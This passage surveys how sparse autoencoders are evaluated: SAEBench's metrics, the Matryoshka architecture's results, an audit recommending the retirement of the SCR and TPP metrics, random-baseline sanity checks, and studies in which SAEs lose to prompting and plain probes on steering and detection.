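SCR automates SHIFT, a method in which a person reads about each latent and decides whether to delete it. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried replacing the person with a language model. Its agreement with human labels was moderate (a kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for professions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Scores with and without the model's filtering had a correlation of 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, so SAEBench leaves this step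 out.

TPP extends the idea to data without a built-in bias. The tester trains a separate probe for each of five professions, finds the latents that matter most to each probe, and zeroes one profession's latents at a time. The same is done for five categories of product reviews. Let $A_j$ be the normal accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the removal of class $i$'s latents. The score compares the damage to the intended probe with the damage to the others:

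$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i = j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

If removing the dentist latents and their counterparts costs the matching probes 30 points of accuracy on average and the other probes 4 points, the score is 0.26. (The paper prints the differences the other way round, which would give a good SAE a negative score.)

### Seven architectures under the same conditions

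Karvonen and colleagues trained and tested more than 200 SAEs across seven architectures: ReLU (the original design), TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka. Each architecture came in three widths (roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and several levels of sparsity. The SAEs reconstruct activations from a middle layer of either Pythia-160M or Gemma-2-2B, two small open language models. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data cannot explain differences in score.

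The architectures differ clearly in reconstruction quality when L0 is below 100. BatchTopK does best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. When L0 is between 100 and 500, most of them are about equally good, though P-anneal and ReLU still do worse.

The ranking changes on other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs rank fifth of seven on reconstruction but lead on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at L0 values from 40 to 200, most of the range that researchers normally use. P-anneal SAEs consistently do better than Gated SAEs on absorption, although Gated SAEs reconstruct better. The five newer designs other than Matryoshka competed mainly on reconstruction, and Karvonen and colleagues found them hard to tell apart on the other metrics. Those designs may therefore have competed largely over differences that matter little to people using SAEs.

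Matryoshka SAEs do not lead on every metric or in every setting. In the announcement of the suite's first full version, Karvonen and colleagues describe them as only "near best" on sparse probing, which leaves four clear wins. ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 scored highest on probing with a single latent. Matryoshka SAEs often have no advantage above an L0 of 200, and their advantage may shrink or disappear at smaller widths. At the largest width, though, they beat the other architectures by 30–40% on SCR and absorption.

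### Why nesting helps

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed the architecture to prevent absorption. They named it after Russian nesting dolls because it trains several SAEs inside one another. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors at every size $m$ in the list $\mathcal{M}$:

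$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. A further term, omitted here, discourages latents that never activate.

In the "short" example, suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the inner group and the "short" latent is in the outer one. If both are active on the word "short", the inner group reconstructs one of the two features and leaves an error of 1, while the full SAE leaves no error. If the "short" latent has absorbed the first letter, the inner group has no active latents and leaves an error of 2. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of activity at each size, the total loss is 1.3 for two separate latents and 2.14 with absorption. In an ordinary SAE, absorption lowered the loss from 0.2 to 0.14. Nesting reverses the incentive because the inner group must reconstruct the input without the specialised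 latent.

Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40. Matryoshka SAEs needed an average of one latent for each first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. But they explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0 values, the language model predicted text about equally well with either reconstruction, so the two-point drop in explained variance may have had little effect on its predictions.

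These five wins are less independent than they appear. Bussmann and colleagues built the architecture to reduce absorption, so its success on the absorption metric shows that the design works as intended, not that it is better in general. Karvonen and Nanda co-wrote the Matryoshka paper, SAEBench and the paper that introduced SCR and TPP, although the SCR and TPP paper predates the Matryoshka design. Chanin's audit advises against using SCR and TPP at all. RAVEL is probably the best evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, because another team devised it for a different purpose and it measures the language model's answers.

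The reversal that SAEBench found with proxy metrics also appears in artificial data, where the true features are known. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features, some of which can occur only together with a more general one, as "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog". Of the five architectures they trained, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite reconstructing the activations poorly.

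However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite result on the same artificial data. It measures the average similarity between true and learned features, with 1 as a perfect match. At a target L0 of 100, Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.375, the lowest of four architectures, while TopK scored 0.825. BatchTopK, which differs from TopK only in how it distributes active latents among inputs, scored 0.489. The large gap between two such similar designs suggests that training settings may have affected the results. The two studies also used different L0 values and similarity measures. Until someone reconciles their results, the artificial data offer only weak support for Matryoshka SAEs.

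Google DeepMind still adopted the design, using Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 3 models (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) said the technique helps SAEs detect more useful concepts. This adoption shows that the finding influenced practice, but it is not an outside endorsement, because McDougall, Conmy and Nanda worked on both SAEBench and Gemma Scope 2.

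### Larger SAEs and different levels of sparsity

Adding latents improves loss recovered and automated interpretability for every architecture, but makes most architectures worse at separating concepts. Between 4,000 and 65,000 latents, absorption increased in every architecture, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores fell for most architectures but generally rose for Matryoshka. Absorption, SCR and TPP scores also worsen with width in Gemma Scope, an older collection of JumpReLU SAEs with up to a million latents each.

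Karvonen and colleagues think the cause is feature splitting, in which a general latent splits into narrower ones. A wide SAE may have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, so removing a fixed number of latents removes less of the general concept. Most architectures still got worse with width when the researchers varied the number of removed latents from 5 to 500, to test whether the cause was simply that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger SAE. Matryoshka SAEs improved, and so did ReLU SAEs, though from the lowest scores of any architecture. Nesting may therefore not be the only way to avoid the decline. All widths had the same amount of training data, so the results don't show what would happen if the larger SAEs trained for longer.

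No single L0 is best for every task. A low L0 often makes latents easier to interpret. A high L0 reduces absorption and improves reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP scores, while sparse probing and SCR scores tend to be best at intermediate values. TPP and RAVEL scores are best at values above 400, far outside the usual range. The disagreement between TPP and SCR is a problem because they are meant to measure nearly the same thing. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that very sparse SAEs have to pack several concepts into each active latent, but that would not explain why SCR behaves differently. They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

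If one paper tests its SAE at an L0 of 40 and another at 160, the second SAE may get a higher TPP score only because of the difference in L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing every new design at several L0 values between 20 and 200, next to baselines trained in the same way. This serves the same purpose as giving two jailbreak attacks the same number of attempts.

### What separate papers could not have shown

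The reversal in the Matryoshka results is the strongest case for shared suites in either field. Readers can see it only if they have both reconstruction and disentanglement scores for the same SAEs, including those of rival architectures. No number of papers reporting only reconstruction could have shown it. Even if each team had added its own disentanglement test, readers would have had one score per architecture on seven different tests, and the scores would not have been comparable.

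The advantage of a suite over a one-off comparison is that the next team doesn't have to repeat the work. Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench's tests and existing SAEs for their paper, and trained their SAEs on the same data with the same settings. They had to train only one new architecture to compare it with six others on a range of metrics. Without the shared SAEs, they would have had to train the other six themselves, and might have trained them badly.

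This has happened to the suite's own designers. In the beta version of December 2024, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all. The researchers believe the earlier SAEs looked good because many of their latents never activated. They had also revised the absorption metric between the two versions to count partial absorption, which may explain some of the change. A poorly trained baseline in a shared set of SAEs can mislead everyone who uses the set, but it only has to be corrected once.

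### Limits of the panel

Six of the eight metrics need labelled concepts or checkable facts, and few such concepts are available. SCR uses eight pairs of classes from two datasets, TPP uses ten classes from the same datasets, and absorption uses only the first letters of words. An SAE with 65,000 latents may represent thousands of concepts that none of these tests cover. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the metrics cannot capture the insights researchers gain from studying latents by hand.

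Some of the metrics distinguish poorly between SAEs. Sparse probing scores fall within a narrow range, and Karvonen and colleagues note that an earlier team found a similar measure noisy even with 61 datasets. The unlearning metric relies on one set of biology questions because Gemma-2-2B scored too low on the alternatives. Unlearning scores also depend heavily on the layer, and for the Gemma Scope SAEs they were near zero at the last layer tested, regardless of width.

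Reconstruction followed the same pattern in both language models, but Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage on SCR only in Gemma-2-2B, not in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think that Pythia-160M is so small that it represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work, and they base their main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B. This is plausible, but the headline comparison then rests on one layer of one model. The advantage may instead depend on the model, and two models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

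A further check compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on an untrained copy of the model with random weights. The untrained model's SAEs should score worse, and they did on most metrics, but they scored higher on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues caution that TPP measures changes in accuracy within one model, and that probes are less accurate on the random model to begin with. TPP scores from different language models therefore shouldn't be compared.

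Karvonen and colleagues do not merge the eight metrics into one score because users have different needs, the metrics differ in scale and noise, and any set of weights would be arbitrary. The table of abilities shows how much the weights would matter. Weighting all eight metrics equally would make disentanglement half the total and reconstruction an eighth, while weighting the four abilities equally would make each a quarter. The first choice would favour Matryoshka SAEs much more than the second. The popular summary that they win on "five of eight metrics" also counts each metric equally, even though all five wins fall under two of the four abilities.

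## Auditing the suite's own metrics

In May 2026 Chanin, one of SAEBench's builders, published an audit of six of the suite's metrics and advised researchers to stop using two of them, SCR and TPP. Most of the audit's checks don't require a list of the language model's true features, so other researchers could use the same procedure on other suites.

The audit starts from five properties that a good metric should have:

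1. It tracks the truth. Where researchers know the true features, better SAEs score higher.
2. It rises as an SAE trains.
3. It has low reseed noise, so the same SAE gets nearly the same score whichever random seed the test uses.
4. It discriminates. Differences between SAEs are clearly larger than the score's jitter from one training checkpoint to the next.
5. It is internally consistent. The ranking of SAEs doesn't depend on settings that are supposed to be interchangeable, such as the number of latents removed.

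Artificial data with known features tests the first property. Scoring SAEs during training tests the second, fourth and fifth, and scoring one finished SAE several times tests the third.

The six metrics are SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and two versions of sparse probing. The newer version, sae-probes, was added to SAEBench after the paper came out. It uses 113 datasets instead of five, so the average depends less on any one of them. It also sets each probe's regularisation strength by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data, so the result depends less on one arbitrary setting. Chanin left out unlearning, which needs chat models, and absorption, which diagnoses a single fault. An outside check of the absorption metric would be useful because Chanin helped to write it.

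### Scoring one SAE five times

For the first test, Chanin ran every evaluation five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the scores is noise in the metric. The table shows some of the results. For SCR and TPP, the number is how many latents the tester sets to zero.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | As a share of the average | Smallest reliable difference |
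|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
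| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

TPP is even noisier when the tester removes fewer latents. With 10 removed, its average was 0.025 and its standard deviation was 39% of that.

The last column is the gap that two SAEs, each scored once, must exceed before a reader can be 95% confident that the gap is not just noise. If each score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two scores has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With $\sigma$ known exactly, the threshold would be $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$. But five runs give only a rough estimate $s$ of $\sigma$, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

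$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

Suppose two SAEs score 0.35 and 0.41 on SCR with 500 latents. The gap of 0.06 is within the noise because it is below the threshold of 0.086. If they score 0.800 and 0.812 on sae-probes with five latents, the gap of 0.012 exceeds the threshold of 0.008, so it is better evidence that the SAEs differ.

Scoring each SAE several times and comparing the averages lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs per SAE, it becomes $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$, or about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five. (The paper gives $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which omit a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.) With three runs, the threshold for SCR with 500 latents falls to about 0.05, so the gap of 0.06 becomes reliable.

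These thresholds don't apply to every SAE. Chanin repeated the test on three more SAEs and suggests that noise varies by up to about a factor of two between them. For SCR with 500 latents, the variation is much larger, with a standard deviation of 0.007 on a Llama SAE and 0.060 on a GPT-2 SAE. A team should therefore measure the noise on its own SAEs. The thresholds also cover only the noise in the test. A reliable difference between two SAEs doesn't establish that one design is better, because training either design again could give a better or worse SAE.

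### Scores that fall during training

For the second test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored each at 28 checkpoints. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretability and the final RAVEL score improved throughout training for all four SAEs.

By contrast, SCR and TPP with 500 latents removed fell for every SAE, as if training made the SAEs worse. TPP rose for all four SAEs with 10 latents removed, but fell for all four with 50 or more. SCR with 10 latents removed fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The steeper decline adds up to about 0.09 over the whole run, three times the smallest reliable difference for that metric.

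Chanin takes a steadily falling score as a sign that the metric responds to something other than quality, which is a little too strong. SAEs are trained for reconstruction and sparsity, and SAEBench's main finding was that an SAE can reconstruct well while separating concepts badly. BatchTopK SAEs are prone to absorption, so they might become worse at separating concepts as they train. But this wouldn't explain why, on the same SAEs, TPP rises over training at 10 latents and falls at 50. Whatever the cause, a team can't use TPP to decide whether further training helps if the answer depends on an arbitrary number of latents.

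### Telling similar designs apart

Researchers usually compare designs that are much more alike than BatchTopK and Matryoshka. To imitate this, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used, from one to four. He trained each version three times with different seeds, and the audit used nine checkpoints from each run.

This set-up makes it possible to split the variance of a score into three parts: differences between versions ($V_{\text{version}}$), between training runs of the same version ($V_{\text{seed}}$), and between checkpoints of the same run ($V_{\text{checkpoint}}$). A useful metric needs a large value of

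$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}.$$

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials. In the audit, it exceeded 20% for only seven of the 34 scores. Four of these are basic measures from the suite's reconstruction tests, and three of those four measure nearly the same thing. The others are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and the final RAVEL score. Another 12 scores showed weak evidence of a difference between versions, and 15 showed none.

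For SCR with 20 latents, the setting that Karvonen and colleagues mostly report, the design accounted for 15% of the variance and the training seed for 68%, so retraining the same design changed the score more than switching designs did. For the original sparse probing with one latent, the figures were 5% and 71%.

On nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents, the winner was different for each of the three training seeds. This proves little by itself, because if winners were random, three seeds would produce three different winners out of four with probability $(4 \times 3 \times 2)/4^3$, or 37.5%, which is about 13 of the 34 scores. Chanin makes the same point and treats the nine only as an illustration.

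The four versions may also be almost equally good. Their reconstruction differed consistently, but nobody knows whether they differ in how well their latents match concepts. If they don't, a good metric should fail to separate them. The result is still a warning to anyone who trains one SAE per design and announces a winner, because one design would come out ahead on many of these scores even when the scores can't reliably separate the designs.

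### Building data with known features

A metric could pass both of these tests and still measure the wrong thing. To check the metrics against ground truth, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, the artificial data that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated from known features.

The 16,384 features are directions in a space of only 768 dimensions. They can't all be at right angles, so they overlap slightly, as researchers think they do in real models. To make one activation, a program decides which features are active, gives each a strength $c_i$, and adds up their directions $d_i$ and a constant offset $b$:

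$$x = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b.$$

The rules for choosing the active features imitate how researchers expect real concepts to behave. A few features are common and most are rare, with frequencies from 40% to 0.05%. About two thirds of them belong to 128 family trees. A child feature can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together, just as "dog" rules out "bird". Features also have weak random correlations with each other. On average, 34 features are active at once.

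The SAE receives only the finished activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving it 4,096 latents, far fewer than there are features, because they expect real SAEs to have too few latents as well. They can then pair each latent with a true feature and average how similar their directions are. They can also use F1 to measure whether each latent is active exactly when its feature is.

Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88, but simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974. The information was therefore present in the activations, and the SAEs did not fully isolate it.

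### Checking the metrics against the truth

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data, five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of three metrics. One sparse probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. Other tasks combine features, because a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to two of the model's features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so this test can't cover them.

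The table shows each metric's rank correlation with the average similarity of directions. The three columns correspond to 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR.

| Metric | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
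| TPP, features outside the SAE's range | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing is a fairly good measure of how well an SAE recovers the true features, but it saturates. With 16 latents, probes on nearly every trained SAE were more than 99% accurate on single features, while the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP with 10 latents does not correlate with the ground truth. It correlates better on features too rare for an SAE of this size to learn, where a good metric should show no correlation.

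With many latents removed, SCR gives better SAEs lower scores. With only 10 removed, its correlation with SAE quality is a respectable +0.65, but it still ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin built the perfect SAE by hand, with exactly the 4,096 most common features as its latents.

A plausible cause is that SCR removes a fixed number of latents. In the perfect SAE, only one or two latents carry the unwanted feature, so removing 10 also deletes at least eight that the classifier may need. In a worse SAE, more of the 10 would carry part of the unwanted feature. This would also explain why the problem grows with the number of latents removed. If so, a version of SCR that stopped once the unwanted feature was gone might work better.

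Chanin also tried SCR with 10 latents on three altered versions of the data, and the correlations were +0.90, +0.30 and −0.10. Each correlation is rough because it comes from only five SAEs, but together they suggest that the +0.65 depends on details of the artificial data that nobody can match to a real language model.

### SAEs with random parts

Another way to check a metric is to run it on an SAE that should score badly. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but got another latent's direction. Its reconstructions would be useless. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability scored it the same as before, because they depend only on when latents are active. SCR fell from 0.208 to −0.002, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. The most reliable metric in the audit therefore does not test the decoder, which is half of the SAE, and the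 two metrics that Chanin rejects are among the three that detected the damage.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) compares trained SAEs with three partly random baselines. The first fixes the latents' directions at random values and trains only the encoder. The second fixes the encoder's weights at random values, so chance largely decides which inputs activate each latent. The third lets each latent's direction change but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

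| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that good scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The first claim is too strong, because they take the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline does well on all of them. In their own tests, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With three runs each, the remaining comparisons may have had too little data to show a difference.

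The strongest baseline is also less random than it looks. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so each latent in this baseline can still learn a lot. The baseline with fixed directions has a fully trained encoder, and sparse probing uses only the encoder, so its probing score of 0.692 isn't surprising either.

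The fairest baseline for sparse probing is the random encoder, which scored 0.638. Karvonen and colleagues got a similar 0.65 by probing the model's raw activations without any SAE. A trained SAE reaches about 0.72, so the metric's useful range is only about 0.08. The smallest reliable difference between two single runs is 0.035, which leaves little room to rank good SAEs.

The RAVEL comparisons have a different weakness. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, when an intervention with no effect would score 0.5. A baseline can therefore come close to the trained SAEs without achieving much.

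Even so, random baselines are easy to add to any SAE paper. Korznikov and colleagues advise teams to train all three alongside a new design on the same data, use several seeds, and report the gap on each metric separately. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also uses a random baseline, to test whether two training runs learn the same latents. In runs with little compute, reconstruction appeared to have converged, but the similarity between runs was within 1.5% of what random directions would give.

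### What remains of the Matryoshka result

Matryoshka SAEs led on five metrics in SAEBench, including SCR and TPP. Chanin did not repeat that comparison of seven architectures, so we can only infer what the audit implies for it.

Matryoshka SAEs were only near the top on sparse probing, so without SCR and TPP their only clear wins are on absorption and RAVEL. The design was built to reduce absorption, and the audit didn't test the absorption metric. RAVEL passed the noise test and was one of the few metrics to separate similar designs, but nobody has checked it against known features.

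The SCR result probably isn't just noise, though. Matryoshka SAEs led by 30–40% at the largest width, while the smallest reliable difference for SCR with 20 latents is about 12% of the average score. They also led at several levels of sparsity, each with its own trained SAE. And in the artificial data, SCR still correlated positively with the truth when 20 latents were removed. But it's unclear what the lead means, because SCR may be rewarding something other than a clean separation of concepts.

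Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reached the opposite result from Korznikov and colleagues on the artificial data, so these data have not settled the matter. One possible reason is that Matryoshka SAEs tend to have many latents that almost never activate on these data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a training term to revive such latents and found that it improved the SAEs, especially at low L0. The data may also favour Matryoshka SAEs, because most of the features belong to hierarchies, which these SAEs are designed to learn. No one knows how hierarchical a real language model's features are.

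### How far the audit reaches

The training tests and artificial tests are narrower than the noise test. All the SAEs that Chanin followed through training came from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and the four most different ones were each trained only once. The artificial data assume that every feature is a linear direction, which may be false for some concepts, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how many features or how much correlation would be realistic. Failing on such data is a serious problem for a metric, since SAEs are designed for exactly this situation, but a metric that passes may still fail on a real model.

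The case against TPP is strong because the metric is noisy, changes direction depending on an arbitrary setting and, at 10 latents, doesn't track the ground truth. The case against SCR is strong at 50 or more latents and weaker at 10 or 20. The other SAEBench authors do not seem to have replied publicly. They had warned in 2025 that some of their metrics were noisy, but named SCR as one that showed clear differences between architectures.

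The audit's findings apply to many papers, including ones with scores Chanin never saw, because every team that runs SCR with SAEBench's settings uses the same procedure. If each team had written its own disentanglement test, the same work would have covered only one paper. Chanin also used the suite's public results to confirm that the audit was running the metrics correctly. On one Gemma Scope SAE, the new scores were within 0.012 of the published ones for every metric except SCR with 500 latents, where the gap of 0.042 was still within the noise.

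Running the noise test on four SAEs took about 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor and $30 in fees for the language model that judges interpretability, so a new paper could reasonably repeat it. Scoring all the training checkpoints took 500 to 650 hours, so that job is better suited to a suite's maintainers.

Finding a flaw in a shared metric is easier than undoing its effects. Replacing SCR and TPP would help future papers, but researchers would need to retest designs that earlier teams dropped because of a low score on either metric.

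## Checking that a better score means a more useful method

Replacing SCR and TPP would make SAEBench more reliable, but the suite would still mostly compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with one another. Other methods can also change a model's behaviour or detect a concept in its activations, and they may work better than even the best SAE. Four teams published comparisons of SAEs with such methods between January and April 2025, and SAEs did not come first in any of them.

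### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with 13 other methods on steering, which means making a model work a concept into its answers, and detection, which means telling whether a text contains the concept. The benchmark uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 chat models. The concepts come from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each one has an SAE latent whose description names it. Each concept also has 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without. The test texts include harder cases, such as a text about a savings bank when the concept is a river bank.

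To steer with an SAE, the tester adds the latent's direction to the model's activations at a chosen strength. A simple alternative, difference-in-means, gets its direction from the training texts:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation on texts with or without the concept. Prompting leaves the activations alone. A language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the tester puts it in front of the user's request.

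Another language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept ($c$), how well it follows the user's request ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, $3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f)$. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any 0 makes the score 0, so a method gets no credit for mentioning the concept in gibberish. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

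| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Prompting steered best on average. It clearly beat the other methods at both layers of the larger model and roughly tied with LoReFT on the smaller one, where LoReFT was 0.003 ahead at one layer. Difference-in-means also scored low, so the steering results are evidence against most ways of editing activations, not just SAEs.

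SAEs detected concepts better when Wu and colleagues used the labeled training texts to choose the latent, instead of relying on its published description. The score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the fault was in the descriptions, which a language model had written. But counting words scored 0.914, so the texts were easy to tell apart without looking inside the model. A latent can also be active whenever a concept appears without making the model write about it, and choosing latents with the labeled texts didn't help steering.

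Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They matched latents to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and steered with the best matches. On several of the 11 forums they used, the SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

The two scores are hard to compare because the LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, and the tags seem to be easier, since prompting also did better on them. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, from SAEs with about 131,000 latents. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't choose only the ones the SAE handles well. They describe AxBench as using one steering strength for every latent, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this supposed difference probably doesn't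 explain the improvement. Still, the rebuttal shows that some latents steer well and that poor descriptions can make them hard to find.

### Plain probes on 113 datasets

Detection has practical uses, such as monitoring a model for signs of deception. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline made the front page, and used them to compare probes trained on SAE latents with probes trained on the model's raw activations.

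An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so it can't add information, but it could present that information in a more useful form. If one latent represents the concept, a probe needs fewer examples to find it and is less likely to learn an accidental pattern. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected SAEs to be most useful when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test data.

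One study measured what SAEs would add for a practitioner who already had five standard kinds of probe, including logistic regression. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the probe that scores best on validation data, then uses it on test data. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and the SAE probe scores 0.91, so the practitioner picks the SAE probe. If it then scores 0.87 on the test data and logistic regression would have scored 0.89, adding the SAE probe made the result worse. Choosing the probe by test score would hide this loss, because the practitioner would have picked logistic regression instead.

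With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was selected by validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAEs lowered average test performance slightly. With as few as two training examples, or with one class making up as little as 5% of the data, adding SAEs made no meaningful difference on average. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong or the test data differ from the training data, so the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression under those conditions. In one of the eight tests with changed data, cartoon characters replaced historical figures. The SAE probe did worse than logistic regression both with wrong labels and with changed data.

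SAEBench's sae-probes metric uses these datasets. It can reliably show which of two SAEs makes the better probe, even though someone who needed a probe would, on average, do at least as well without an SAE.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of probes trained to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. The training set of 4,046 examples combined HarmBench requests with harmless instructions, and some of the prompts included jailbreaks. The researchers used a further 3,850 examples, partly from AdvBench, to test whether the probes still worked on data from other sources and on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

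An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe fitted the training data but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also got worse when it used the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

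SAEs did help in one way, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end. The team removed these differences before the main comparison. The ordinary probe might otherwise have learned them, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in their own datasets without SAEs.

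Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave basic SAE research lower priority because of several failures, including those reported in AxBench and Kantamneni's study, and known faults such as absorption. They did not call SAEs useless, and wanted future work to focus on SAEs' limitations instead of small gains in reconstruction. Their study and Kantamneni's are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. However, Nanda also helped build SAEBench and had little reason to want SAEs to fail.

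### Swapping one variable in MIB

The fourth comparison tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses four kinds of task, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B.

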